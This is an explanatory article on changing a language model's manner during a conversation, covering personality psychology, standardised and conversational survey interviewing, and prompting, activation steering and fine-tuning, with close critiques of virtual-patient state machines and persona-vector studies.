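# Changing a language model's personality during a conversation, and its use in adaptive interviewing

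## What it means for a model to change personality during a conversation

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, always writes in some manner, whether friendly or cool, deferential or assertive. A developer can set that manner before a conversation starts or change it partway through, so that the same model sounds gentle in one reply and businesslike in the next. Researchers have proposed models that change manner in this way for medical training, tutoring and customer support. Such models could also suit interviewing, because what people will tell an interviewer depends partly on how the interviewer behaves.

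Suppose a model is interviewing commuters for a transport survey. It asks a man how he gets to work, and he types "Bus." The model replies warmly, "Thank you. Buses can be hard going. What is the journey like for you on a bad day?" He types "It's a bus." The model then replies briskly, "Understood. Two quick questions and we're done. How often does it run late?" He answers that it runs late twice a week, and that each time he misses his connection and loses half an hour's pay. The model's manner changed from warm to brisk between its two replies and, less obviously, its question changed from open-ended to specific.

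### Traits, states and personas

A trait is a lasting tendency in how someone behaves, such as extraversion. A personality state is the level of a trait that someone shows at one moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) explains that a state has the same content as its trait and differs only in how long it lasts, which is a shorter time. For example, an introvert can be in a highly extraverted state for twenty minutes at a sister's wedding.

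A language model's "personality" is a description of the text it produces. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, gave personality questionnaires to two early models. They were studying the personality a reader might perceive, and stated that they did not assume the models were like people.

A persona is the character a developer tells a model to play, including its role, background and traits. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (Sutcliffe, 2024) treats "personality" and "persona" as interchangeable, having found that authors use one word in one paragraph and the other in the next for the same concept. The distinction is useful for an interviewer that changes, because its personality can change while its role stays the same. For example, "Ana from the transport authority"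 can keep the same job and purpose while becoming less warm from one turn to the next.

Researchers usually describe personality traits using the Big Five. Openness means being imaginative and willing to try new things. Conscientiousness means being organised and self-disciplined, extraversion means being outgoing and assertive, and agreeableness means being kind and tolerant. Neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions, and Caron and Srivastava score it in reverse as emotional stability. Each trait is a scale, and everyone falls somewhere on it.

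The psychologists William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a distribution of states. On this view, an interviewer that is warm and then brisk five minutes later can still have a trait, which would seem impossible if a trait were simply a lasting tendency. For example, if a person rates several times a day for two weeks how outgoing they have just been, on a scale from 1 to 7, the frequencies of the scores form a curve that describes their extraversion. Its centre shows how outgoing they usually are, and its width shows how much they vary.

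The curves are wide. *Traits and Types*, a chapter of a personality textbook, reproduces Fleeson's 2001 data, in which a typical person's behaviour on each trait covered almost the whole seven-point scale within two weeks. Someone who is agreeable on average will therefore sometimes behave less agreeably than someone who is not. Bauditz and colleagues cite estimates that differences between people account for only 18 to 33 percent of the variance in Big Five states. The rest comes from variation within each person from moment to moment, plus some measurement error. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which behaviour varied more within people than between them, but a person's standing on a trait still predicted their overall level of the matching behaviour.

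Whole Trait Theory also explains why states change. People have goals and respond to the situation they are in. A nurse who is curt in an emergency and tender at a bedside has reasons for both and will probably act the same way tomorrow, so the nurse's behavior varies without being inconsistent. It would be inconsistent if the nurse were tender one day and curt the next in the same situation for no reason, or if the whole distribution of states shifted in one direction as a conversation went on.

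It is unclear how far this theory applies to language models. A person's distribution of states comes from years of habits and goals, whereas a model's comes from its training and any rule a developer has written, and may not have a stable centre. Researchers can still apply the theory by measuring how widely a model's states vary across many situations and whether similar situations bring back similar states.

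### Warmth, dominance and what they invite

The Big Five describe what people are like in general. To describe how someone behaves towards another person, many psychologists use the interpersonal circumplex, which has two axes. In *Attachment Manifestations in Daily Interpersonal Interactions* (Kaurin, Pilkonis and Wright, 2022), these are agency, which runs from submissive to dominant, and communion, which runs from cold to warm. In that study, 263 students rated their own and the other person's behaviour in everyday interactions on two sliders from −50 to +50, so each person's behaviour became a point on a plane. An impatient official might be rated +30 for dominance and −20 for warmth.

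The two descriptions overlap. Extraversion is roughly a blend of dominance and warmth, and agreeableness a blend of submission and warmth, so the axes of the circumplex lie at about 45 degrees to those two traits. Making an interviewer "more extraverted" is therefore likely to make it both friendlier and pushier, which may not be what the developer wanted.

According to the circumplex's principle of complementarity, people tend to match each other's warmth or coldness, but respond to dominance with submission and to submission with dominance. When someone breaks this pattern, by meeting friendliness with coldness or an order with a counter-order, psychologists call the exchange anti-complementary and expect both sides to find it unpleasant. The commuter's "It's a bus" was a small example. The brisk reply matched his coolness and took the lead, so he only had to follow.

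In *Are We on the Same Wavelength?*, Sadler, Ethier and colleagues (2009) looked for complementarity moment by moment. Observers used a joystick to record each partner's dominance and warmth in 50 mixed-sex pairs. In most pairs, the two partners' behaviour followed shared cycles. Complementarity predicts such cycles, but they do not by themselves show that one partner's behaviour caused the other's.

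Complementarity also doesn't settle what an interviewer should do. With a cold respondent, a designer could apply the principle by making the interviewer equally cool, to keep the exchange comfortable, or by keeping the interviewer warm, in the hope that the respondent becomes warmer.

### Three places to change a model's traits

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's activations. The model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine how each layer computes them. A developer who wants a warmer model can therefore change the input text, the activations or the weights.

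Changing the text usually means changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation. If "Be patient and encouraging" is replaced with "Be brief and direct", the next reply follows the new version. This works even on models that a company offers only through a website. Caron and Srivastava gave an early demonstration with BERT and GPT-2, two small models from before the chatbot era. They put a sentence such as "I am always the life of the party" in front of a Big Five questionnaire, and the scores tended to move in the direction it implied. The correlation between expected and observed shifts was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2, both across all the sentences and as an average for individual sentences. Some of that may have been copying, since a model could repeat the word "always", and correcting for this lowered the averages to 0.25 and 0.40.

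Changing the activations goes by the name of activation steering. Developers first need a trait vector, a direction in the activations that raises or lowers the expression of one trait. A common recipe is to run many warm texts and many cold ones through the model, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. While the model writes, they add the result to its activations. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, write the step as

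h′ = h + β · v / ‖v‖

where h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is the trait vector and ‖v‖ is its length. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so β alone sets the strength of the push. A negative β pushes the other way, and a developer can pick a new β at every turn. The weights stay as they were, but the developer must have access to the model's internals.

Changing the weights means fine-tuning the model, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Running a training job between two questions is impractical, so fine-tuning suits a lasting trait better than a passing state, unless the developer prepares several versions beforehand and switches among them.

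Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared all three on several models. The table gives some of their results for emotions such as anger and joy in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model.

| Method | Free text shows the target emotion | Model picks that emotion as its own in multiple choice | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector in two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
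| Vector in all layers, weaker | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector in all layers, stronger | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

Prompting did best overall. The stronger vector beat it on free text only by making the prose far less fluent, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat a fluency score below 4 as a failure of the method. Prompting lacked fine control over intensity, which a vector offers through β. That control could matter a good deal for an interviewer that needs to be slightly less effusive without becoming cold. The tasks were separate exercises, such as completing an ambiguous story, so they did not test how well any of the methods works over a long conversation.

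Such comparisons also depend on which model is used for each approach. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the same three approaches on 50 behaviours, from personality traits to imitations of public figures. It used Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning, but the much more capable GPT-4 as the prompting baseline. Any advantage for prompting could therefore be partly due to GPT-4's greater capability.

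### Who decides that a reply was warm

The table's percentages for free text come from a model judge, a language model that scores or compares another model's outputs. Researchers use model judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and a study may need scores for tens of thousands of replies. Banayeeanzade and colleagues had GPT-4o name the emotion in each text and grade its fluency. They also collected human ratings for some measures.

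A model judge needs checking against people because it can be consistent and still wrong. It may reward a caricature, for example by counting exclamation marks as warmth, or miss the same things as the model it is grading. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues, 2026), which describes a virtual patient for training doctors, reports a version of this problem. GPT-4.1 wrote practice sentences for each level of warmth and dominance, and these tended to show the trait plainly, whereas real people write messages like "Okay" and "No". The researchers therefore tested their automatic scorers on 109 more realistic messages, using the median rating from three people with a background in psychology as the standard. Curt respondents write the messages that are hardest to score, and they are also the people an adaptive interviewer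 most needs to respond to well.

The table also shows that the result depends on the measure. With the weaker vector in all layers, GPT-4o found the target emotion in 72.7 percent of the free texts, but the steered model picked that emotion as its own only 1.7 percent of the time. For an interviewer, the text is surely the better guide, since respondents see the text.

### Two traditions of interviewing

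Long before language models existed, survey researchers were arguing about how far an interviewer should adapt. In standardised interviewing, everyone gets the same words in the same neutral manner. *Quantitative conversations* (Bell, Fahmy and Gordon, 2014) quotes one organisation's instructions, which tell interviewers to ask questions exactly as written, in order, and never add anything. Even a probe, a follow-up question that asks for more detail or a reason, must not hint at an answer. The best argument for standardisation is that it makes answers comparable. If two people hear different questions, or the same question from a friendly interviewer and a bored one, their answers may differ because of the interview. Researchers use the term "interviewer effect" for a change in answers caused by who or what asks the questions, and how.

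Conversational interviewing is based on the observation that the same words can mean different things to different people. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) gives the example of a man who babysits for several people and is asked whether he had more than one job last week. A strictly standardised interviewer has to let him decide whether babysitting for several people is one job or several. A conversational interviewer may explain that the survey counts it as one. On this view, interviewers should standardise the meaning of a question, even if the words then differ between respondents.

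The evidence for clarification is good. In Conrad and Schober's earlier laboratory study, respondents answered about invented people, so the right answers were known. Standardised and conversational interviews both produced very accurate answers in simple cases. In complicated cases, conversational interviews were almost 60 percent more accurate but took more than three times as long. In the 2000 study, 227 people answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020) reports that 22 percent of answers changed when the second interview was conversational, against 11 percent when it was standardised again. A changed answer is not necessarily a better one, but the purchases people listed to support a "yes" fitted the official definitions 95 percent of the time after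 a conversational interview and 57 percent after a standardised one. Hubbard and colleagues then found a similar benefit for opinion questions. Conrad and Schober note in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* that people may still understand a question differently in standardised interviews, and that interviewers may behave differently in conversational ones.

Human interviewers do not behave very much alike under standardisation either. Bell and colleagues analysed recordings of 23 interviews from a British poverty survey with strict rules. The interviewers, who were experienced and had agreed to be recorded, read 55 percent of the questions word for word and made small changes to another 37 percent. Nearly half of their probes were leading.

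Interviewers also adapt to respondents to help them open up, but the evidence for this is much weaker. *The relationship between interviewer-respondent rapport and data quality* (Sun, Conrad and Kreuter, 2021) studied 125 people interviewed by eight professionals. Respondents who felt more rapport disclosed more on highly sensitive questions. *The Effect of Rapport on Data Quality in Face-to-Face Interviews* (Horsfall, Eikelenboom and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly 2,900 interviews from a Dutch study of depression and anxiety. High rapport was associated with fewer missing answers, but also with more socially desirable answers about money troubles and dealings with the police. Rapport counted as high when both sides called the interview pleasant, and people with no money troubles may simply have had more pleasant interviews. Neither study assigned rapport at random, so neither shows what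 effect friendliness has.

### Adapting the questions and adapting the personality

In adaptive interviewing, the questions, the interviewer's manner, or both depend on the respondent's earlier answers. The two are easy to confuse, and Conrad and Schober warn against this, since their interviewers explained concepts, which is different from building rapport. Their results support changing what an interviewer says about a question, but provide no evidence for having the interviewer become warmer or more assertive. An explanation can also be checked against what the survey's designers meant by "job", but there is no official definition of the right amount of warmth.

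Research on language models has the same gap. Many of the AI interviewers tested so far choose their questions as they go but keep one personality throughout, while much of the work on changing a model's personality uses simulated dialogues with no human respondent.

In the bus survey, the model changed its manner and its question at the same time. It dropped the sympathy and replaced an open question about bad days with a narrow one about lateness, which a man in a hurry could answer in three words. He may have started talking because of the new tone or because the second question was easier. To find out, a researcher would need to randomly assign respondents to four interviewers, one for each combination of tone (warm or brisk) and question (open or narrow). Even then, some of the model's replies would be hard to classify. For example, "Sorry to press you, but why?" combines a probe with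 an apology, which is part of its manner.

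## A virtual patient whose manner is set by a state machine

An interviewer's tone is easier to study if a developer can change it separately from the questions. The developer can do this by keeping the tone in its own part of the system prompt and rewriting only that part at each turn. Pielage and colleagues, at the University of Münster, did this for a virtual patient that medical students can use to practise calming an angry person.

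The patient is Herr Schneider, whose appointment a clinic has postponed several times at short notice. The user plays the member of staff who has to deal with him. He starts out dominant and cold, and a state machine then sets how dominant and warm he should be in each message. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by a rule, as a traffic light does. The same program could run an interviewer, although Herr Schneider mostly answers questions rather than asking them.

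### From the user's message to the patient's reply

Suppose the user writes, "I'm so sorry about this, Herr Schneider. Let me see what I can find." GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scores the message twice from 0 to 10, once for dominance and once for warmth. The program uses these scores to update an estimate of the user's state, then uses that estimate to update the patient's state.

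Each axis has five states, from 0 (very submissive or very cold) to 4 (very dominant or very warm). The axes move independently, so the patient can be in any of 25 combinations of states. Complementarity is built into the rules for moving between states. On warmth, the user pulls the patient towards the user's own state. On dominance, the program first reverses the order of the states, so a very submissive user pulls the patient towards being very dominant.

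Pielage and colleagues wrote a short instruction for every state. In the coldest state, the model has to give a brief, distant reply without small talk, and in the warmest, a cordial reply with a personal note. In the most dominant state, it has to question the other person's last suggestion and set conditions. The program gives GPT-4.1 one instruction from each axis, a fixed description of Herr Schneider and the conversation so far, and GPT-4.1 writes the reply. In the version that people tried, every instruction began "In your next message", so it applied to only one reply before a new pair of instructions was used.

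Anyone can read the texts to see what instructions the model had at a given turn. The method is coarser than activation steering because it has no setting between state 2 and state 3.

The texts also mix up warmth and dominance. The text for low warmth tells the model to leave the initiative to the other person, which is submissive rather than cold, while the text for very high dominance tells it to take the lead. If a patient is in both states, GPT-4.1 gets both instructions, and the state machine doesn't determine which one it follows. Herr Schneider starts close to this combination.

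### How the patient's state changes

The patient's next state on each axis is a random draw. The program calculates the probability of each state as a weighted sum of four terms:

next state = 0.1 × default + 0.5 × current + 0.3 × old + 0.1 × outside

Each term is itself a set of five probabilities, one for each state. The default term is a normal curve (a bell curve) centred on the state in which the patient starts, and the current term is a normal curve centred on the state he is in now. The outside term comes from the estimate of the user. The old term is a running record of earlier pulls on the patient. After each turn, the program updates this record with the same weights, but leaves out the current state. The remaining weights add up to only 0.5, so it doubles them:

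new record = 0.2 × default + 0.6 × old record + 0.2 × outside

For the patient, the standard deviation of the normal curves is a tenth of the distance between neighbouring states. Almost all of each curve then falls on one state, so treating the curves as points makes little difference.

Suppose a patient's default warmth, current state and entire record are all at 0, and the user is steadily friendly, at state 3. On the first turn, only the outside term points to state 3, so the patient has a 0.10 chance of moving there. State 3 then makes up 0.2 of the record, which raises the chance on the next turn to 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16.

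| User's message | Record's share on state 3 | Chance of moving from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| After many more | tends to 0.50 | tends to 0.25 |

These chances apply while the patient is still hostile. By the fourth message, there is a 52 percent chance that he has warmed up at least once. Once he is in state 3, the current term makes him more likely to stay there. The probability that he stays tends to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75, and otherwise he goes back to state 0.

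The patient tends to stay in the same state for two reasons. Half of the total weight is on his current state, so he stays in it on most turns. The record also changes slowly, so a fourth friendly message has about twice the effect of the first. If the user then turns cold, the record's share on state 3 shrinks by 40 percent per turn, so one curt message does not cancel the effect of ten kind ones.

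But the default term never goes away, so in the long run this patient spends half his turns at 0, no matter how friendly the user is. A real patient who had received an apology and a new appointment would probably not have a one-in-four chance of turning hostile again at every message.

He also jumps straight from very cold to warm. Pielage and colleagues wanted moves to neighbouring states to be more likely than moves to distant ones, in line with psychological theories of personality, but curves this narrow hardly reach the neighbouring states. Under the same rule, warmth averaged over many conversations rises smoothly, to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 after the first three messages, and eventually approaches 1.5. This gradual rise in the average does not show that any individual patient changed gradually.

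The example simplifies the user's side. In the study, the outside term was the user's running record, which defaulted to 2 (neutral). If every message scores as 3, that record tends towards two thirds on state 3 and one third on state 2. This again treats the curves as points, which is a rougher approximation here because the user's curves are wider. The patient would then sometimes move to 2 instead of 3, but his total chance of leaving 0 would be the same.

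Pielage and colleagues write that the user's estimate always takes the most probable state while the patient's state is drawn at random, but their table of settings lists the reverse. The written description must be correct, because in the example the probability of staying at 0 is always at least 0.75. A patient who always took the most probable state would therefore never warm up, but the patient in the study did.

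### Scoring warmth and dominance from short messages

The patient can respond sensibly only if the score for the user's message is roughly right. To test the scoring, Pielage and colleagues compared several models' scores with the three experts' median ratings of the 109 German messages. The experts agreed only moderately, so no model could be expected to match their ratings every time. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none, was 0.602 for dominance and 0.581 for warmth.

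The researchers also trained a very small model, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, in two ways. In one they trained a small set of added weights, and in the other they replaced the final layer with one that outputs a score directly. Large models received either a short prompt or a longer one that named the interpersonal circumplex and gave an example. The table shows how often each scorer matched the experts exactly or came within one point on the 0 to 10 scale. The last row shows the calculated rates for picking a number at random.

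| Scorer | Dominance: exact | Dominance: within one | Warmth: exact | Warmth: within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, untrained for the task | 2.0% | 26.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 0.5B, added weights | 25.7% | 62.4% | 7.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 0.5B, new final layer | 22.9% | 51.4% | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, short prompt | 29.8% | 73.1% | 20.2% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, short prompt | 10.1% | 33.0% | 22.9% | 52.3% |
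| GPT-4.1 mini, long prompt | 7.3% | 26.6% | 29.4% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4.1, long prompt | 5.5% | 24.8% | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Random guess | 9% | up to 27% | 9% | up to 27% |

GPT-4.1 mini with the long prompt scored the messages in the user study. On warmth it was among the best, with an average error of one point. On dominance its average error was 2.6 points, and it matched the experts on 8 of the 109 messages. With the short prompt it matched them on 11. Random guessing would do about as well as either. Pielage and colleagues do not explain how they convert eleven possible scores into five states, but if each state covers about two points, an error of 2.6 points will usually put the user in the wrong state.

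Counting exact matches may make the models look worse than they are. A scorer that is always three points too high will almost never match the experts, but it will still put the messages in the right order. This may have happened with GPT-4.1, which matched only 1.9 percent of dominance ratings with the short prompt, far fewer than random guessing would. A correlation between the model's scores and the experts' would show whether it did, but the article doesn't report one. A constant error would still matter, because the state machine uses the level of the scores as well as their order.

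The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini for both axes because it did better than the full GPT-4.1. This is a little surprising, since Llama 3.3 70B was far better on dominance and their design allows a different model for each axis.

In their abstract, Pielage and colleagues claim that small tuned models keep "comparable precision" to large ones. This is fair for dominance, where the better small model matched 25.7 percent of the ratings and the best large one matched 29.8 percent, a gap too small to mean much with 109 messages. The claim is wrong for warmth, where the better small model matched 17 messages exactly and GPT-4.1 matched 35. The training method that worked best for dominance did slightly worse than random guessing on warmth. A developer who wanted to reduce the cost of scoring could reasonably use a small model for dominance, but not for warmth.

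Part of the difficulty is that short messages contain little evidence of personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had models estimate people's Big Five traits from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the estimates with the people's questionnaire answers. No correlation exceeded 0.27, and when GPT-4o mini had only 100 tokens of text, most were below 0.06. The estimates were still very consistent between runs, so rerunning the model is a poor way to check a score.

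A longer exchange seems to help. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model scored personality from an interactive conversation, in which it could ask follow-up questions when an answer was ambiguous. Its scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with those from a 50-item questionnaire. But the scores for extraversion and agreeableness, the two traits that overlap with warmth and dominance, differed significantly from the questionnaire's.

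Both studies measured lasting traits against what people think of themselves, whereas Herr Schneider's program scores how a single message comes across. A warm person can send a cold message, and the program would be right to score it as cold. The studies therefore don't rule out scoring states, though they suggest that a single "Okay" is not enough to tell what someone is like.

### Forty conversations with Herr Schneider

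In the user study, 40 people chatted with Herr Schneider in German. Users were friendly to him, and on average he moved from hostile to helpful, so the two sides converged on warmth. The pattern for dominance was less clear. He was very dominant at first and users were submissive, as complementarity predicts, but most users then settled at a moderate level of dominance, and his dominance fell too.

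In conversations of more than 15 turns, some users became more dominant because repeated appointment conflicts frustrated them. Herr Schneider should then have become more submissive, but occasionally he became very dominant again. Pielage and colleagues attributed this to the randomness of the transitions. The default term would also produce this effect, since it keeps pulling him back to where he started. In one conversation of 50 turns, he and the user took turns being dominant while their warmth changed together.

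Pielage and colleagues conclude that the system adapts to users and also "influences user behavior", which makes it useful for training people to calm others down. The claim that it adapts is well supported, though the adaptation is partly built into the program. The rule pulls the patient's warmth towards the user's, so friendly users will make him warmer on average. His dominance falls for a similar reason. After the program reverses the order of the states, a user in the middle of the range pulls him there too. These results show that the program runs as intended.

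The claim about users is much weaker, because no comparison group spoke to a patient whose manner stayed fixed. GPT-4.1 mini rated users as submissive when the virtual patient was dominant, but its dominance scores were about as accurate as random guesses. Someone who has to apologise for a clinic's repeated mistakes will also probably be deferential to any patient. Users' later frustration is better evidence that something in the conversation affected them, though they may have been reacting to the lack of a suitable appointment and not to his manner. Participants said after the study that he had annoyed them as a real person would, but a patient who was rude throughout might have done the same.

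Herr Schneider might have softened even without a state machine. His fixed description tells the model to cooperate once someone makes a usable offer, and to end the conversation politely when they have agreed on the next step. The neutral warmth text also tells the model to be friendly if the other person is friendly. If he became friendlier after a user offered him Friday at ten, the cause could have been these instructions or the state machine.

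To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign users to one of three patients. The first would adapt to the user, the second would stay cold, and the third would replay the sequence of states from another user's conversation. The third patient would change as much as the first, but not in response to the user. Raters who did not know which patient each user had met could then rate the users' messages.

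Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, ran a simpler experiment with chatbots that each kept one manner throughout. They randomly assigned 312 people to a friendly or a direct chatbot, which helped them find an embassy on a map. People with the friendly chatbot were more satisfied and more often found the embassy (76 percent against 62 percent). That chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, so tone may not explain all of its success. Pielage and colleagues infer that users change how they write, but this experiment found little sign that people changed their writing to match the chatbot's manner. A short navigation task may give people less reason to adjust their tone than an angry patient does.

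### Comparing an adaptive patient with a fixed one

*Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) describes a similar system that did have a comparison. Its patient changes how much she discloses instead of how warm or dominant she is. After each message from a trainee therapist, a model awards up to six points for empathy and up to two for exploration, which means inviting the patient to say more. The program then adds to a running total:

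increase = 0.2 × (0.15 + empathy + 3 × exploration) + a little random noise

The patient is guarded until the total reaches 4.5, then shares personal matters, and discloses the most sensitive ones once the total reaches 10. A trainee who earns one point for each skill adds 0.83 per turn and needs six turns to reach the middle level. A trainee who earns no points adds 0.03 per turn and would need 150 turns. Apart from the noise, the total never falls, so a trainee who insults the patient after winning her trust loses no points. Herr Schneider's rule has the opposite fault, because he can become hostile again without provocation.

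Twenty clinicians and trainees held 80 conversations, half with the adaptive patient and half with a fixed one. On a scale from 1 (guarded) to 3 (high disclosure), the adaptive patient rose from about 1 to 2 over most of the session, while the fixed patient started at about 1.7 and stayed there. The comparison was biased towards the adaptive patient, because the fixed patient's prompt contained all her secrets from the first turn. The researchers therefore tried a prompt that told the patient to start guarded and open up gradually. With this prompt, the patient still made sensitive disclosures on 42 percent of turns, against 15 percent for the adaptive patient. They ran this test on recorded trainee messages, which could not change in response to the new patient, so it is only a first indication that a state machine limits disclosure in a way a good prompt cannot.

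The same study checked whether the patient's replies matched her state, which Pielage and colleagues do not report doing for Herr Schneider. The level of disclosure in her replies matched the level set by the program on 65 percent of turns. For an interviewer built this way, a log of its states would therefore be an unreliable record of how it behaved. The 65 percent figure may itself be unreliable, because it comes from GPT-4o mini, which also wrote the replies and scored the trainees.

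Participants did not necessarily notice the adaptation. They rated the adaptive version of Sam, a guarded teacher and one of the two characters, as somewhat less adaptive than her fixed version (2.7 against 3.2 out of 5, a difference that could be due to chance). They may have read her slow disclosure as unresponsiveness. The study had a comparison group, but it mainly measured how trainees affected the patient and does not show whether an adaptive patient changes how trainees behave.

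The weights are another weak point of these systems. Pielage and colleagues chose theirs by trial and error, and suggest fitting them to real conversations in future versions. The weights for empathy and exploration, by contrast, were rounded from estimates based on nearly 2,000 hours of therapy transcripts. Yet in the study, exploration accounted for almost all of the change in disclosure, and empathy for almost none, so even weights based on data may not suit a new setting.

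In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) propose learning the choice of behaviour instead. Their virtual psychiatric patient, which is still work in progress, has seven feelings, four stances towards the clinician, eight kinds of reply and three levels of strength, or 672 combinations. An algorithm tries combinations, receives a reward for each reply and gradually favours the combinations that did well in similar situations. It also learns from data how much weight to give to keeping the previous turn's feeling or stance. However, the reward depends partly on a model's judgement, so the algorithm could learn to produce caricatures.

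### Separating passing states from lasting changes

Herr Schneider's default state doesn't change during the conversation, so even after fifty kind messages he is as hostile by nature as he was at the start. That is reasonable for a training exercise of a few minutes. A character that meets the same person for months might need to change more permanently, but its personality would soon drift if every passing mood could alter it.

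*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by keeping two records. One contains the character's lasting "beliefs", meaning its traits, needs, values, goals, strategies and life story. The other contains its current state, which a model works out at each turn from the beliefs, the previous state, the situation and relevant memories. The beliefs stay fixed during a turn. To change them, the system must propose a specific edit, cite the events that support it, and test the old and new versions side by side on copies of the character. An edit that passes becomes a new numbered version, and the system keeps the earlier ones.

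An interviewer could use the same division. If the developer kept the lasting part fixed throughout a survey and let only the state vary, every respondent would meet the same interviewer, even if it was brisk with some and gentle with others.

Fu and colleagues tested their system on one character, the title character of the television series *Young Sheldon*. They built his beliefs from the first season and let the system revise them after each of the next six seasons. After the third season, for example, it added the belief that he should calm himself and accept things for now when his family overrules him. In a test scene, his mother asks him to suspend his university classes. The old version argued with her, while the new one gave way for the moment and asked about alternatives.

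In general, though, the revisions made little difference. Across 48 scenes, a model judge gave the full system's replies 4.48 out of 5, and 4.45 to a version that kept the first season's beliefs and had no memory of later episodes. A version with only the current dialogue scored 2.77, so most of the benefit came from having a detailed persona. The same model wrote and judged the replies, with no human raters. All six reviews ended in a revision, so the test didn't show whether the system would refuse to make an unwarranted lasting change.

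## Adding trait vectors to a model's activations at each turn

Activation steering allows finer changes in manner than Herr Schneider's state machine. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that picks a new steering strength for each of the Big Five personality traits before every reply. They tested it on simulated dialogues with no human users, and language models did most of the judging.

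### Extracting a trait vector

The vectors come from a procedure that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". The procedure needs only a written description of a trait. Feng and colleagues extracted two vectors for each of the Big Five traits, one for each end of the scale. Extraversion, for example, has an "outgoing" vector and a "solitary" one.

First, a capable language model (here Claude 3.7 Sonnet) turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring guide. One prompt in each pair instructs the model to show the trait, and the other instructs it to show the opposite. For "consistent", the low end of openness, one prompt calls for traditional, established methods and the other for novel ones. The questions are ones whose answers can show the trait, such as how to learn a new skill from scratch.

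The model that the developer wants to steer then answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt. While it writes, the program records its activations at one layer and averages them over each answer. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, the trait vector is again the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

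Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction should remove most of the topic's effect and leave the trait's. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers. If the outgoing answers averaged (3, 1) and the solitary ones (1, 2), the outgoing vector would be (2, −1). Real lists are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B.

To steer the model, the program replaces the activations h at that layer with

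h + αv

for every token it writes. With α = 0.5, activations of (4, 4) would become (5, 3.5). The coefficient α does the same job as β in the formula that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used, but this formula doesn't divide by the vector's length, so at the same α a longer vector pushes harder.

The choice of layer matters a lot. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, with α = 1. Adding the "careless" vector at layer 20 produced answers that scored 84.4 out of 100 for carelessness. At the other four layers, the score never exceeded 17.5.

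### Scaling, adding and subtracting vectors

Feng and colleagues then applied one vector at a time at several strengths. GPT-4.1 mini scored, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers to the other half of the questions showed the trait.

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 (unsteered) | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent (low openness) | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
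| Dependable (high conscientiousness) | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing (high extraversion) | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary (low extraversion) | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate (high agreeableness) | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
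| Calm (low neuroticism) | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Steering changed some traits a lot. The score for "outgoing", for example, rose from 45.4 without steering to 97.7 at the highest strength. The unsteered model already scored high for compassion, dependability and calmness, so those vectors had little room to raise the scores, but they still lowered them when applied with a negative coefficient.

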